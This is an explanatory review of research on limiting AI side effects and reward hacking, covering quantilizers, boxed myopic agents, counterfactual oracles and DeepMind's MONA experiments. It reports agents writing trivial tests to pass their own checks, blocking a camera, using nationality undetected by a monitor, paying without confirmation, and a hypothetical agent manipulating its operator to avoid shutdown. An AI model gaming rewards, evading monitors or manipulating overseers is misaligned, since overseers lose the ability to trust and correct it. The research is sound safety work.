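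On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, violations fell from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66 in a model with 4 billion parameters. The agent's productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per attempt, so the drop in violations didn't come from doing less. But the agent completed only 10% of the tasks, and the agent without penalties completed only 12%, so the result can't show whether a capable agent would follow the rules when breaking them was the easiest way to succeed.

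When Li and Shi tried the penalty without any reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. The Game of Life agent also did nothing when the penalty's weight was too high. Claude Code ran Li and Shi's experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, so it would be especially useful for someone else to repeat the experiments.

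A developer can also label each tool instead of each forbidden step. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, every tool's declaration states whether it only reads information, makes a change that can be corrected, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email or paying for an order. The agent has to propose any irreversible call and wait for the user to agree before making it. A program can check from the record whether the agent followed this rule, so no person or language model has to judge.

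Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model made 94 irreversible tool calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it made none. In an online shop whose tools the model had never seen, the untrained model made 7 such calls in 547 tasks, and the trained versions made between 24 and 37. When asked to buy something, the trained versions paid without confirmation about half the time or more.

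The model had apparently learned to ask before using tools with particular names, and it had lost some of its earlier habit of asking before spending money. Writing the labels into the tool descriptions and varying the tool names during training reduced violations in the shop only from 24 to 19, a difference that may be due to chance. Training the model to prefer good actions over bad ones reduced them to 5, but success in the shop fell from 84% to 67%. An organisation that tested only the office tasks would have concluded that the problem was solved.

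Later training could also weaken an agent's safe behavior, since developers usually keep improving an agent after teaching it to be safe. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool-using agents kept 84% of their gains in safety when further training rewarded only helpfulness. A language model scored the agents' safety, so the scores don't reflect any unsafe behavior it overlooked. Even if an agent's safe habits last through later training, it might not apply them in a new setting.

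Lists are easy to check and need no baseline or estimate of what the agent could achieve. Claude Code's classifier doesn't need to predict every consequence either. But a list covers only what somebody thought of. A rule against deleting a database won't stop an agent from overwriting every entry with a blank, while a good impact measure would penalize both equally. In the Game of Life, the penalty protected green patterns that weren't part of the reward or the auxiliary goal. A label such as "irreversible" covers more cases than a list of commands, but somebody has to label each tool correctly, and a general tool such as a command line can take both harmless and irreversible actions.

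### Do impact measures only work in simple worlds?

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) objects that impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds. The measures require information about the state of the world, which an agent in an open-ended setting can't fully observe. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) share Lindner and colleagues' concern about the choice of baseline and add that the agent needs information about how its environment works.

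The Game of Life experiments weakened the first objection in 2020, because the agent saw only part of a world with billions of states. But this world was still a game with fixed rules, and the agent could practise in it for millions of steps. Calibrated Collective Oversight goes further, because its overseers judged patches to real software after seeing only a few files, and nobody had to define the state of the project or predict what the patch would change.

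The method's penalty measures how differently overseers rate two actions, so a harmful patch that looks ordinary to all of them will have a small penalty however much it changes. Someone must also still detect the harm after the action. This was easy in the programming test because the experimenters knew where they had planted flaws. A company that could reliably find such flaws in its own code would have much less need for the penalty.

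Overman and Bayati report that four ways of picking the default, or baseline, gave rates of harm between 9.8% and 11.1% for a target of 10%. The rate stays near the target because the weight compensates for a different default. This answers the objection about the choice of baseline only for the rate of harm, and it doesn't help where no available action is safe.

Saisubramanian and colleagues studied agents that don't know an action is harmful. In their example, a robot pushes a box across a rug because its designers never considered that this would make the rug dirty. They propose two remedies, both of which depend on a person noticing the dirt. The robot can learn a penalty from people's feedback, with a limit on how much the penalty may slow its work, or people can rearrange the room.

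Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take without a human. If experience has shown that sequences of a certain length carry very little risk, regulators could permit slightly longer ones. They would not need to describe the state of the world, because an agent's actions are easy to record. But they could extend the limit safely only if they had noticed any harm the shorter sequences caused.

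## Limited optimisation and short horizons: what has been proved

A designer can change how hard an agent pursues its reward instead of adding a penalty to that reward. A rough description of the task is often a fair guide to ordinary actions, but the highest-scoring action may be one the designer never considered. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to maximise its score in a pinball video game by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

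An agent that stops short of the maximum should do such things less often. A designer can also shorten the period over which the agent collects reward, so that it gains less by planning ahead. Researchers have proved results about both ideas, but only under strong assumptions.

### Why "good enough" allows extreme plans

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility (how well the agent expects the plan to meet its goal) reaches a set level. If an investor asks a satisficer for a profit of at least £1,000, buying government bonds might qualify, but so would spreading a rumour that crashes the market and earns £10 million, because any plan that is expected to earn enough is acceptable, however extreme it is.

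The plan a satisficer adopts therefore depends on how it searches. If it starts with the plans people commonly use, it will probably stop at a harmless one. If it picks at random from everything it could physically do, most of the qualifying plans may be ones no person would consider. A very demanding threshold is also risky. If the agent has to be 99.9999% sure of the profit, ordinary investments no longer qualify, leaving only plans that give it unusual control over the outcome.

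A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the job, since a program that makes as much money as possible will almost certainly make £1,000. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) raises this objection in summarising work by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. LessWrong's *Satisficer*, an index of forum posts, lists an earlier post on this worry, Stuart Armstrong's "Satisficers want to become maximisers" (2011).

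### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor's alternative, called a quantilizer, is an agent that chooses at random among the better actions in a distribution, *D*, that people have some reason to trust. *D* might give the probability that a person would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks from these in proportion to their probabilities under *D*. If *D* describes human behaviour, the quantilizer imitates people when *q* is 1, and as *q* approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions people might take.

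The method limits expected harm, and the proof is short. Under *D*, the probabilities of the actions in the top fraction add up to *q*. The quantilizer divides each of them by *q* so that they add up to 1, and gives all other actions a probability of 0. (An action on the boundary may get only part of its share.) If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, then for every action

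*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Let *h*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of choosing directly from the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody, including the overseer, would recognise the harmful actions.

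Suppose that 1 in 10,000 actions drawn from the trusted distribution is harmful. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer does harm in at most 1% of its choices. It reaches that limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. If harmful actions are as common at the top as elsewhere, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. But reward hacking tends to produce high scores, so a designer should plan for the 1% rate.

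If the agent makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the 100 choices came from the trusted distribution itself, the chance would be about 1%. A coding agent can easily make 100 choices in a single session.

Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee of this kind. If an agent is 100 times as likely as people are to take some action, and all the harm comes from that action, its expected harm is 100 times theirs. A designer who will accept at most a hundredfold increase in expected harm must therefore cap the probability of every action at 100 times the human level. Within that cap, the agent gets the most utility by moving as much probability as it can to the best actions, as a quantilizer does.

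Carey points out that some obvious alternatives lack this protection. For example, a designer might reward an agent both for completing the task and for resembling people. If the agent always takes the action with the highest total reward, it may consistently do something that people hardly ever do.

Best-of-*N* sampling has a similar bound. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the *N* samples, and the chance of that is at most *N* times its probability in a single sample. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100. However, the samples come from the language model, so the bound is useful only if the model's ordinary answers are safe.

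### Choosing the fraction

A smaller *q* makes the agent's actions more useful but the guarantee weaker. Suppose the usefulness of the actions in the trusted distribution is spread evenly from 0 to 100 points. As before, 1 in 10,000 of these actions is harmful, and each harmful action loses 5,000 points.

| *q* | Average usefulness | Highest possible chance of harm | Guaranteed average after harm |
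|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.01% | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.1% | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1% | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 10% | −400.05 |

Going from imitation to the top tenth gains 45 points of usefulness and adds at most 4.5 points of expected harm. Going from there to the top hundredth gains only 4.5 points and may add 45. The best choice depends on how common and serious the harm is, which the designer may not know. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 100, the guarantee at *q* = 0.1 would fall from 90 to −405.

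A quantilizer is also unlikely to take actions that people almost never take. If a person would find a particular cure in only one attempt in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will find it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Finding it reliably would require a *q* of about one in a million, which would make the bound on harm useless. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where very good human performance would be enough.

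It isn't clear how much performance developers would have to give up in practice. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a trade-off between safety and performance as inherent in methods of this kind. It says researchers had not tested most of them in leading systems and leaves open whether they can compete with ordinary training. The main exception it names is myopic training with an overseer's approval, the approach behind MONA.

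### Where the trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good apple, even if nobody has checked any of them. But the paper raises the question of where such a distribution would come from.

Records of what people do are the obvious source for a quantilizer's trusted distribution, but they include people's mistakes. If people make a mistake 1% of the time, and it scores higher than anything else they do, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will make it every time. When mistakes are common, the bound offers no protection. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so a quantilizer that used their decisions as its trusted distribution could approve all of them.

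Normal behaviour also changes over time. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its job to a maximiser if doing so were very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That was a reasonable hope in 2015. Programmers now routinely start AI agents, so a distribution drawn from their current behaviour would make delegation quite likely.

Long tasks are harder still, because an agent that quantilizes each step can assemble unusual plans from fairly ordinary steps. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, each of which people take 1% of the time. If people choose each step independently, they carry out the whole plan once in 10 billion attempts. But if each step scores highest among the actions available at that point, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 carries out the plan every time.

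The agent could instead quantilize over complete plans, which would limit the chance of this plan to one in 100 million. The designer would then need to know how likely people are to carry out each complete plan, but people leave far fewer records of whole projects than of single steps.

Taylor's guarantee also assumes that the effects missing from the agent's utility can only be bad. Carey considers the case where they can also be good. Suppose one human action in 10,000 does a million points of unmeasured damage, and another one in 10,000 does a million points of unmeasured good. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look safe. If only the damaging action scores in the top 1%, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may take it 1% of the time and never take the beneficial one. It then loses 10,000 points per choice on average. Carey proves that if unmeasured effects have no limit in either direction,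 only plain imitation has a guarantee.

### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line quickly but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling but earned reward for leaning forward. The third was the pinball game, where the designer didn't want the agent to trap the ball but the score didn't reflect this. The quantilizers learned by copying the best-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts.

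In all three games, the maximisers exploited the flaw and did worse than the quantilizers. The quantilizers were also compared with an agent that imitated all the human attempts. In the hopping game, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger fractions did barely better. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines", which is true of the maximisers but not of imitation.

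Of the three games, the theory provided a guarantee only for pinball, yet the quantilizers did best in the hopping game. A shortage of pinball data may be part of the reason. There were 380 recordings, so the top 1% would be about four games, which is very little to learn from.

### Three meanings of short-sightedness

Quantilizers limit how strongly an agent selects its actions, but say nothing about how far ahead it plans. Researchers who call an agent short-sighted, or myopic, may mean any of these:

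- It doesn't value distant outcomes. Its goal covers only a short period.
- Its training didn't depend on distant outcomes. Developers reinforced each action only by its immediate reward.
- It doesn't model distant outcomes. Its predictions stop early or leave certain subjects out.

An agent can be short-sighted in one way but not in others. A chess program might foresee a checkmate twenty moves away but choose its moves only to make the next capture. A short cycle of rewards doesn't guarantee short-term goals, since a worker paid by the day may still save for retirement. An agent with plans for the next century might be unable to predict anything beyond next week.

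Discounting makes an agent value distant outcomes less, but it doesn't limit the agent's planning horizon well when distant payoffs are large. With a discount factor of 0.5, a payoff of 10,000 ten steps away is still worth 10,000 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 9.8, so the agent would give up an immediate reward of 9 to get it. Lowering the factor to 0.1 would reduce the payoff's present value to a millionth of a point, but a large enough payoff could still change the agent's choice.

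A ceiling on the reward limits the influence of distant rewards. If the agent can earn at most 1 point per step, all rewards from the tenth step onwards add up to less than 0.002 points at a discount factor of 0.5. Even this could decide between two actions with the same immediate reward. A hard cut-off is more reliable, because rewards after it count for nothing, however large they are.

### An agent in a sealed room

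Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine such a cut-off with a physical barrier. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator asks to leave, the door opens only after the agent has received a reward of 0 for all remaining steps.

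BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. Its actions cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximise. Taking over the world would not increase that reward, even if BoMAI knew how. An agent with no such cut-off could gain from taking power, because it could then set its own reward.

However, BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from, and it could get this wrong. It might model its reward as the number the operator types, or as the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. Both models fit all past experience as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. If BoMAI used the second model, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee good behaviour.

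Their remedy gives the agent a strong initial preference for explanations that need little memory during an episode. It multiplies each explanation's starting probability by a factor β, between 0 and 1, for every unit of memory the explanation needs. An explanation in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks events outside. If β is 0.5 and tracking those events takes 20 extra units, the second explanation's starting probability is about a millionth of what it would otherwise be.

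Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0, eventually rely only on explanations that give it no reason to influence the outside world. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. These proofs need several assumptions:

- The agent's initial list of possible explanations includes the true one. The agent would therefore have to simulate the whole world, along with many alternatives.
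- Any sufficiently accurate explanation that ties its reward to the outside effects of its actions needs more memory than the true explanation.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed, and nobody tampers with the computer.

The first assumption makes the design impossible to build as described. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the second from a public ranking of learning programs, in which the better-performing programs used more memory when they were for larger environments. This pattern is only loosely related to how a very capable agent would model the world outside its room.

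The safety theorem also doesn't specify when the agent becomes safe. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, has only informal arguments about the period before that. The main argument is that the agent should learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens. That is plausible, but a single bad episode could do lasting damage before the agent has learned this.

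BoMAI also depends on the operator's judgement, so it has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the mistakes and try again. They suggest using the next episode to ask the agent for the best argument against its proposal.

This underestimates the danger of wrong answers. Operators can carry a flawed drug design out of the room and use it on patients, although the agent never aimed to harm anyone. The agent also has a reason to flatter, deceive or frighten the operator into giving a higher reward. It would also gain by persuading the operator not to leave early, since it loses the rest of its reward when the operator leaves.

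### An oracle that earns reward only for unread answers

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but it can still influence the world because people act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. The paper's counterfactual oracle would have no reason to give such an answer.

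The oracle answers a question, such as what a company's profit will be. In a small, random share of cases, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real result, and scores the answer automatically. In all other cases, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true result, *o* is the answer, and *S* is the score.

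A suitable score is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises large errors heavily. Suppose the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 10. An answer of 7, the mean, has an average penalty of 9, compared with 18 for an answer of 4. The oracle does best by giving the average profit it expects.

A manipulative answer would earn the oracle nothing, because the reward is zero whenever somebody reads the answer. The oracle doesn't know in advance whether people will see its answer, so it always gives its honest forecast of what will happen if nobody does.

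A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can differ from what happens when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6, and the profit rises to 7.8 if people read the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts, but not for those that people read.

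An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have answered 10.5 instead, because publishing that number makes it come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). That forecast would have been perfectly accurate and nearly doubled the company's profit. The less accurate oracle is safer here because it doesn't choose its forecast to be self-fulfilling.

Warnings are another case where it is more useful to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people usually want to act on a prediction of danger and so make it false. An oracle that makes this kind of forecast lets them do so. The paper also proposes an oracle whose answers go unread only in the imagined world it uses for planning, so the operators would not have to discard any real answers.

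In the original design, the operators have to discard some of the oracle's answers unread. The oracle is scored only on these hidden answers, so if the operators hide 1% of them, it needs about 100,000 questions to receive 1,000 scores. The operators also can't put a question whose answer was hidden to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

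The questions must also have answers that a machine can check. To ask whether a medical treatment works, the operators would have to test the treatment in the cases where nobody reads the oracle's answer. The design therefore replaces a fallible human rater with a scoring program, which somebody has to write correctly and protect from the oracle, since the oracle would gain by manipulating it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People always read its answer, so it could still favour a self-fulfilling answer. Its reward must cover only one question at a time, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many answers, each harmless on its own.

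Splitting a question between two such oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose a five-bit message is too short to be dangerous, but the operators need ten bits. Two oracles could supply five each, but the operators have to check and score the first oracle's half before running the second. Otherwise, the two might coordinate on a harmful combination.

### Leaving subjects out of an agent's model

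BoMAI and the counterfactual oracle are meant to be safe however much they know. Another proposal would keep an agent from modelling particular subjects. An agent with no model of human minds couldn't plan a deception by working out what its operator would believe. It might still be useful in chemistry or engineering, where many problems don't involve people's thoughts.

However, the agent could still learn to manipulate people without a model of human minds. If certain phrases bring higher ratings, training can reinforce them even if the agent doesn't represent why they work. Lacking that model would also make the agent worse at interpreting ambiguous requests and predicting whether a plan would upset somebody.

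More speculatively, Arbital suggests that designers may need a general solution to the problem of distant powerful agents, such as preventing an AI system from modelling these "remote hackers" at all. A system that tries to infer what causes its observations might consider whether such an agent is producing them, perhaps in a simulation. If it took this possibility seriously, it might act to please that agent instead of its operators.

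It would be hard to enforce either restriction on a capable system. Cohen and colleagues expect that a sufficiently advanced agent in their sealed room would infer that an outside world exists without ever seeing it. Almost any text that people write contains information about people, so a language model has already learned a great deal about them from its training data, and its developers would need a way to confirm that they had removed this knowledge. BoMAI's preference for explanations that use little memory is milder, since it discourages the agent from relying on those that use more without forbidding them.

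### From the theorems to trained systems

The proofs about BoMAI and the counterfactual oracle concern agents that pursue a specified goal exactly. Developers adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. In short-sighted training, a network with long-term goals may score as well as one whose goals are limited to the current episode, if it predicts that low scores would lead its developers to change it.

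Short-sighted training should still help because, unlike ordinary training over long tasks, it doesn't reward an agent for preparing for the distant future. A long-term goal would have to come from somewhere else, such as earlier training on text by people who plan ahead. Researchers would have to test trained systems to find out how often this happens, because it can't be derived from the theorems.

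Another objection is that useful work often needs foresight. A programmer may spend a week writing tests that become useful only months later, and an agent that values only today's reward would skip them. An overseer can solve this by rewarding the agent as soon as it writes the tests, as MONA does, but the overseer then has to foresee their value.

The agent can still supply some of the foresight, since it can predict the distant future without having goals for it. A counterfactual oracle could forecast a company's profit ten years from now, although each unread answer would take ten years to score. BoMAI could write a ten-year plan within one episode, but its reward would depend on how good the plan looked to the operator during that episode.

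Short horizons also do little to prevent harm that happens quickly. An agent can delete a database in a second, and it has a reason to do so if that raises its reward before the session ends. BoMAI's sealed room, rather than its short horizon, removes many such incentives. A coding agent with internet access has no such room, so it needs other safeguards against quick, harmful shortcuts even if it optimises only for reward in the current session.

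## Training an agent one step at a time: the MONA experiments

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), a training method that rewards useful preparation without letting later events reinforce that preparation. The foresight comes from an overseer, who judges how useful each action is likely to be.

### Hacks that take one step or several

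In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two actions that earn the reward together but not separately. An agent might disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have caught.

Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch than single-step ones. With ten options at each step, an agent has 10 billion possible sequences of ten steps. Its early actions can also spoil evidence that the overseer needs later, or lead to situations that nobody has seen before. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward, but they can only do this if they notice the problem. MONA is meant to stop training from teaching multi-step hacks even when nobody can detect them, but single-step hacks have to be handled by other methods.

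### What each method reinforces

Where ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected discounted total *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, MONA keeps the immediate reward *r*ₜ and replaces the rest with the overseer's approval, *A*ₜ:

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing the outcome.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests earn 0.9 from the overseer, and the program that has to pass them earns 0.5. Trivial tests earn 0.8, but the program then earns 1.0. Ordinary training without discounting adds the two rewards, so the agent learns to write trivial tests, for a total of 1.8 rather than 1.4. MONA trains the choice of tests only on the reward for the tests, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise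 that trivial tests make cheating possible, as long as the overseer rates them at least slightly lower than thorough ones. If the overseer gave them 0.95, MONA would also teach the agent to write trivial tests.

The example also shows why rewarding each step separately isn't enough. Developers often call this process supervision, but they usually still train the agent to maximise the sum of the rewards, so a reward at the end can reinforce a bad action at the start.

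Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which things an agent has an incentive to control, meaning things it could get more reward by setting directly. With ordinary training, these include every later state and reward. With MONA, they include the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but nothing after the current step. The agent can therefore gain by making the overseer overrate its current action, but not by making the overseer easier to fool later.

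The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in the training objective. In MONA's diagram, no such path runs through a later state, so the objective gives the agent no incentive to control later states. Like the earlier results on short-horizon agents, the theorem describes the training objective, and a trained network could still have long-term goals from another source.

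### Easy tests, then easy programs

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short programming problems and set aside another 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the agent wrote ten tests. An untrained copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length.

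Both training methods used exactly the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also let the program's reward reinforce the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used a list already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed them all. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more training reward, but the MONA agent's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

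The rewards in this experiment very strongly favoured trivial tests. The score for test quality had only a tenth of the weight of the score for the program, so an agent that gave up all of it would lose just 0.1 points. The length penalty on a typical program was between 0.2 and 1.0 points, and an agent that wrote trivial tests could avoid most of it with a one-line program. Even an agent that could pass thorough tests would therefore gain by writing trivial ones. The experiment is good evidence that the incentive matters, but it can't show how often a commercial coding agent would do the same. The researchers also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well to show any improvement.

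Trivial tests can be correct, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agent didn't write them too. Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, about this. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave comprehensive tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions didn't mention them. He added that the agent had no strong initial tendency to write trivial tests, and that nothing in MONA reinforced them. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. Both agents tried the hack during training, so MONA didn't succeed merely because its agent never came across it. But the result probably depended on an overseer that scored good tests somewhat higher than bad ones.

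### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the agent reviewed made-up loan applications and was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application without the nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention or hint of it. The agent then approved or rejected the application using only the rewritten text.

Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision in every case, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it in 70% of cases. A rewarded decision earned 1 point and any other decision lost 1, so an agent that used only income and expenses could average 0.4 points per decision (0.7 − 0.3).

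The ordinary agent scored higher than this, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, so nationality was still influencing its decisions. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and the same change made little difference to its score.

Farquhar and colleagues later discovered that in one experiment they had accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it, so the monitor's penalty probably hadn't led it to hide that use. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, which limited what it tried. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that penalties from a monitor teach agents to evade it, but it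 is still evidence that an agent can learn to base decisions on something its monitor doesn't detect.

The MONA experiments also tested whether the hack really took two steps, by having an untrained model make the decisions from the agent's rewritten text. Early in ordinary training, this model did nearly as well as the agent, so the hack required little coordination between the steps. By the end, the agent did clearly better, so it had learned to use its rewritten text in a way the untrained model couldn't.

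MONA does not prevent the second half of such a hack. Filan pointed out that if the rewritten text happens to contain traces of nationality, the agent gets more reward in the second step by using them. Lindner thought this might happen with stronger training, but expected it to be much less likely when a hack needs more information than the single yes-or-no fact needed here.

### Two boxes and a camera

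Training language models over many steps was difficult when the project began, so the researchers used a grid world to study longer tasks. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes on a four-by-four grid into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. But the agent earns 1 point for every box, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The agent loses 0.01 points per move. If the intended solution took 10 moves, it would earn 0.90 points, and a hack that took 25 moves would earn 1.75.

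The approval came from a simulated expert that pushes in only one box. For each action, the agent received the reward this expert could expect to earn from that point on. Blocking the camera doesn't help the expert, so it brings no extra approval.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which training added up the rewards, from one (MONA) to all 50. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. It started to block the camera once the horizon was long enough to include the payoff, and the horizon needed was shorter from some starting positions than from others. In a version of the task that required several boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe.

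In a separate test with a neural network, MONA training started with an agent that always blocked the camera and replaced this habit with the intended behaviour. This shows that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

They then added random errors to the approval. A one-step agent failed at the task more often as the errors grew, but a somewhat longer horizon could make up for this without leading to the hack. Lindner told Filan that noise did much less harm than he had expected, and that a range of roughly 5 to 15 steps could still work. The range shrinks as the approval gets worse, because the agent has to look further ahead to succeed, while the horizon at which it can find the hack stays the same. A developer who can't detect the hack won't know how long a horizon is safe.

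When the random errors in the approval had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box, the agent hacked more than it did with no approval. But without approval, it needed a longer planning horizon to complete the task.

Random errors are also the easiest kind to tolerate. Lindner acknowledged that a systematic error could be more dangerous if it favoured actions that prepare a hack. He didn't expect people to have such a bias, but the experiments didn't test one. This is a serious gap because overseers' errors are often systematic.

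### When the overseer waits for results

An overseer could try to improve the forecasts by checking how things turn out. The researchers tested this with the loan applications. A fixed copy of the model made each decision from the agent's rewritten text, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent soon learned to write text that led the copy to use nationality. The protection failed because the agent could still prepare a hack for the copy to complete, even though it could no longer prepare one for itself.

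If the overseer instead let the agent finish the task and then passed the final reward back to each action, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on results. Under the safest kind, overseers reward an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, so Farquhar and colleagues think overseers should often judge whether an action looks useful for a capable agent continuing from that point, without seeing what the agent does next.

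A perfect forecast of future reward isn't safe either. The MONA paper proves that if the approval equals the reward that the best possible agent would go on to earn, MONA also produces the best possible agent, and it offers this as proof that MONA need not make an agent less capable. But the best possible agent is the one that earns the most measured reward, which in the grid world means blocking the camera. The simulated expert made MONA safe because it always acted as the designers intended. An equally accurate forecast of what a hacking agent would earn would have encouraged the hack.

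### Approval from a learned model

The expert in the grid world knew exactly what the designers wanted, which real overseers often don't. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the expert with a model that had to learn what to approve. This single-author preprint covers only the grid world.

Heath first confirmed the published figures using data that the MONA team had released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath didn't rerun the full training, so this wasn't an independent replication.

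For the new experiments, Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

In the other 88%, the agent apparently did neither. Its average score of −0.363 fits this, because an agent that wandered for all 50 steps would score −0.5. Heath warns that the lack of hacking may only reflect incompetence, since an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has few chances to hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

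A classifier that predicts hacking also has to be trained on known examples of it. MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can recognise, so even a successful version of this overseer would leave the most important case untested.

### Which errors reach the agent

MONA limits the effect of some of an overseer's errors but passes others on to the agent. The table compares MONA with ordinary training on the same step-by-step rewards, and assumes that the overseer forecasts without seeing results.

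| Overseer's error | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't realise that an action prepares a later hack | The later payoff reinforces the action | The payoff has no effect, so the agent learns the action only if the overseer prefers it for another reason |
| Makes random mistakes in forecasts | Later rewards can partly correct them | The agent becomes less competent, but doesn't learn to seek the later payoff |
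| Consistently overrates a bad action | The agent learns it unless later losses outweigh the approval | The agent learns it |
| Foresees a high reward but not the harm behind it | The agent learns the hack | The agent learns the hack |
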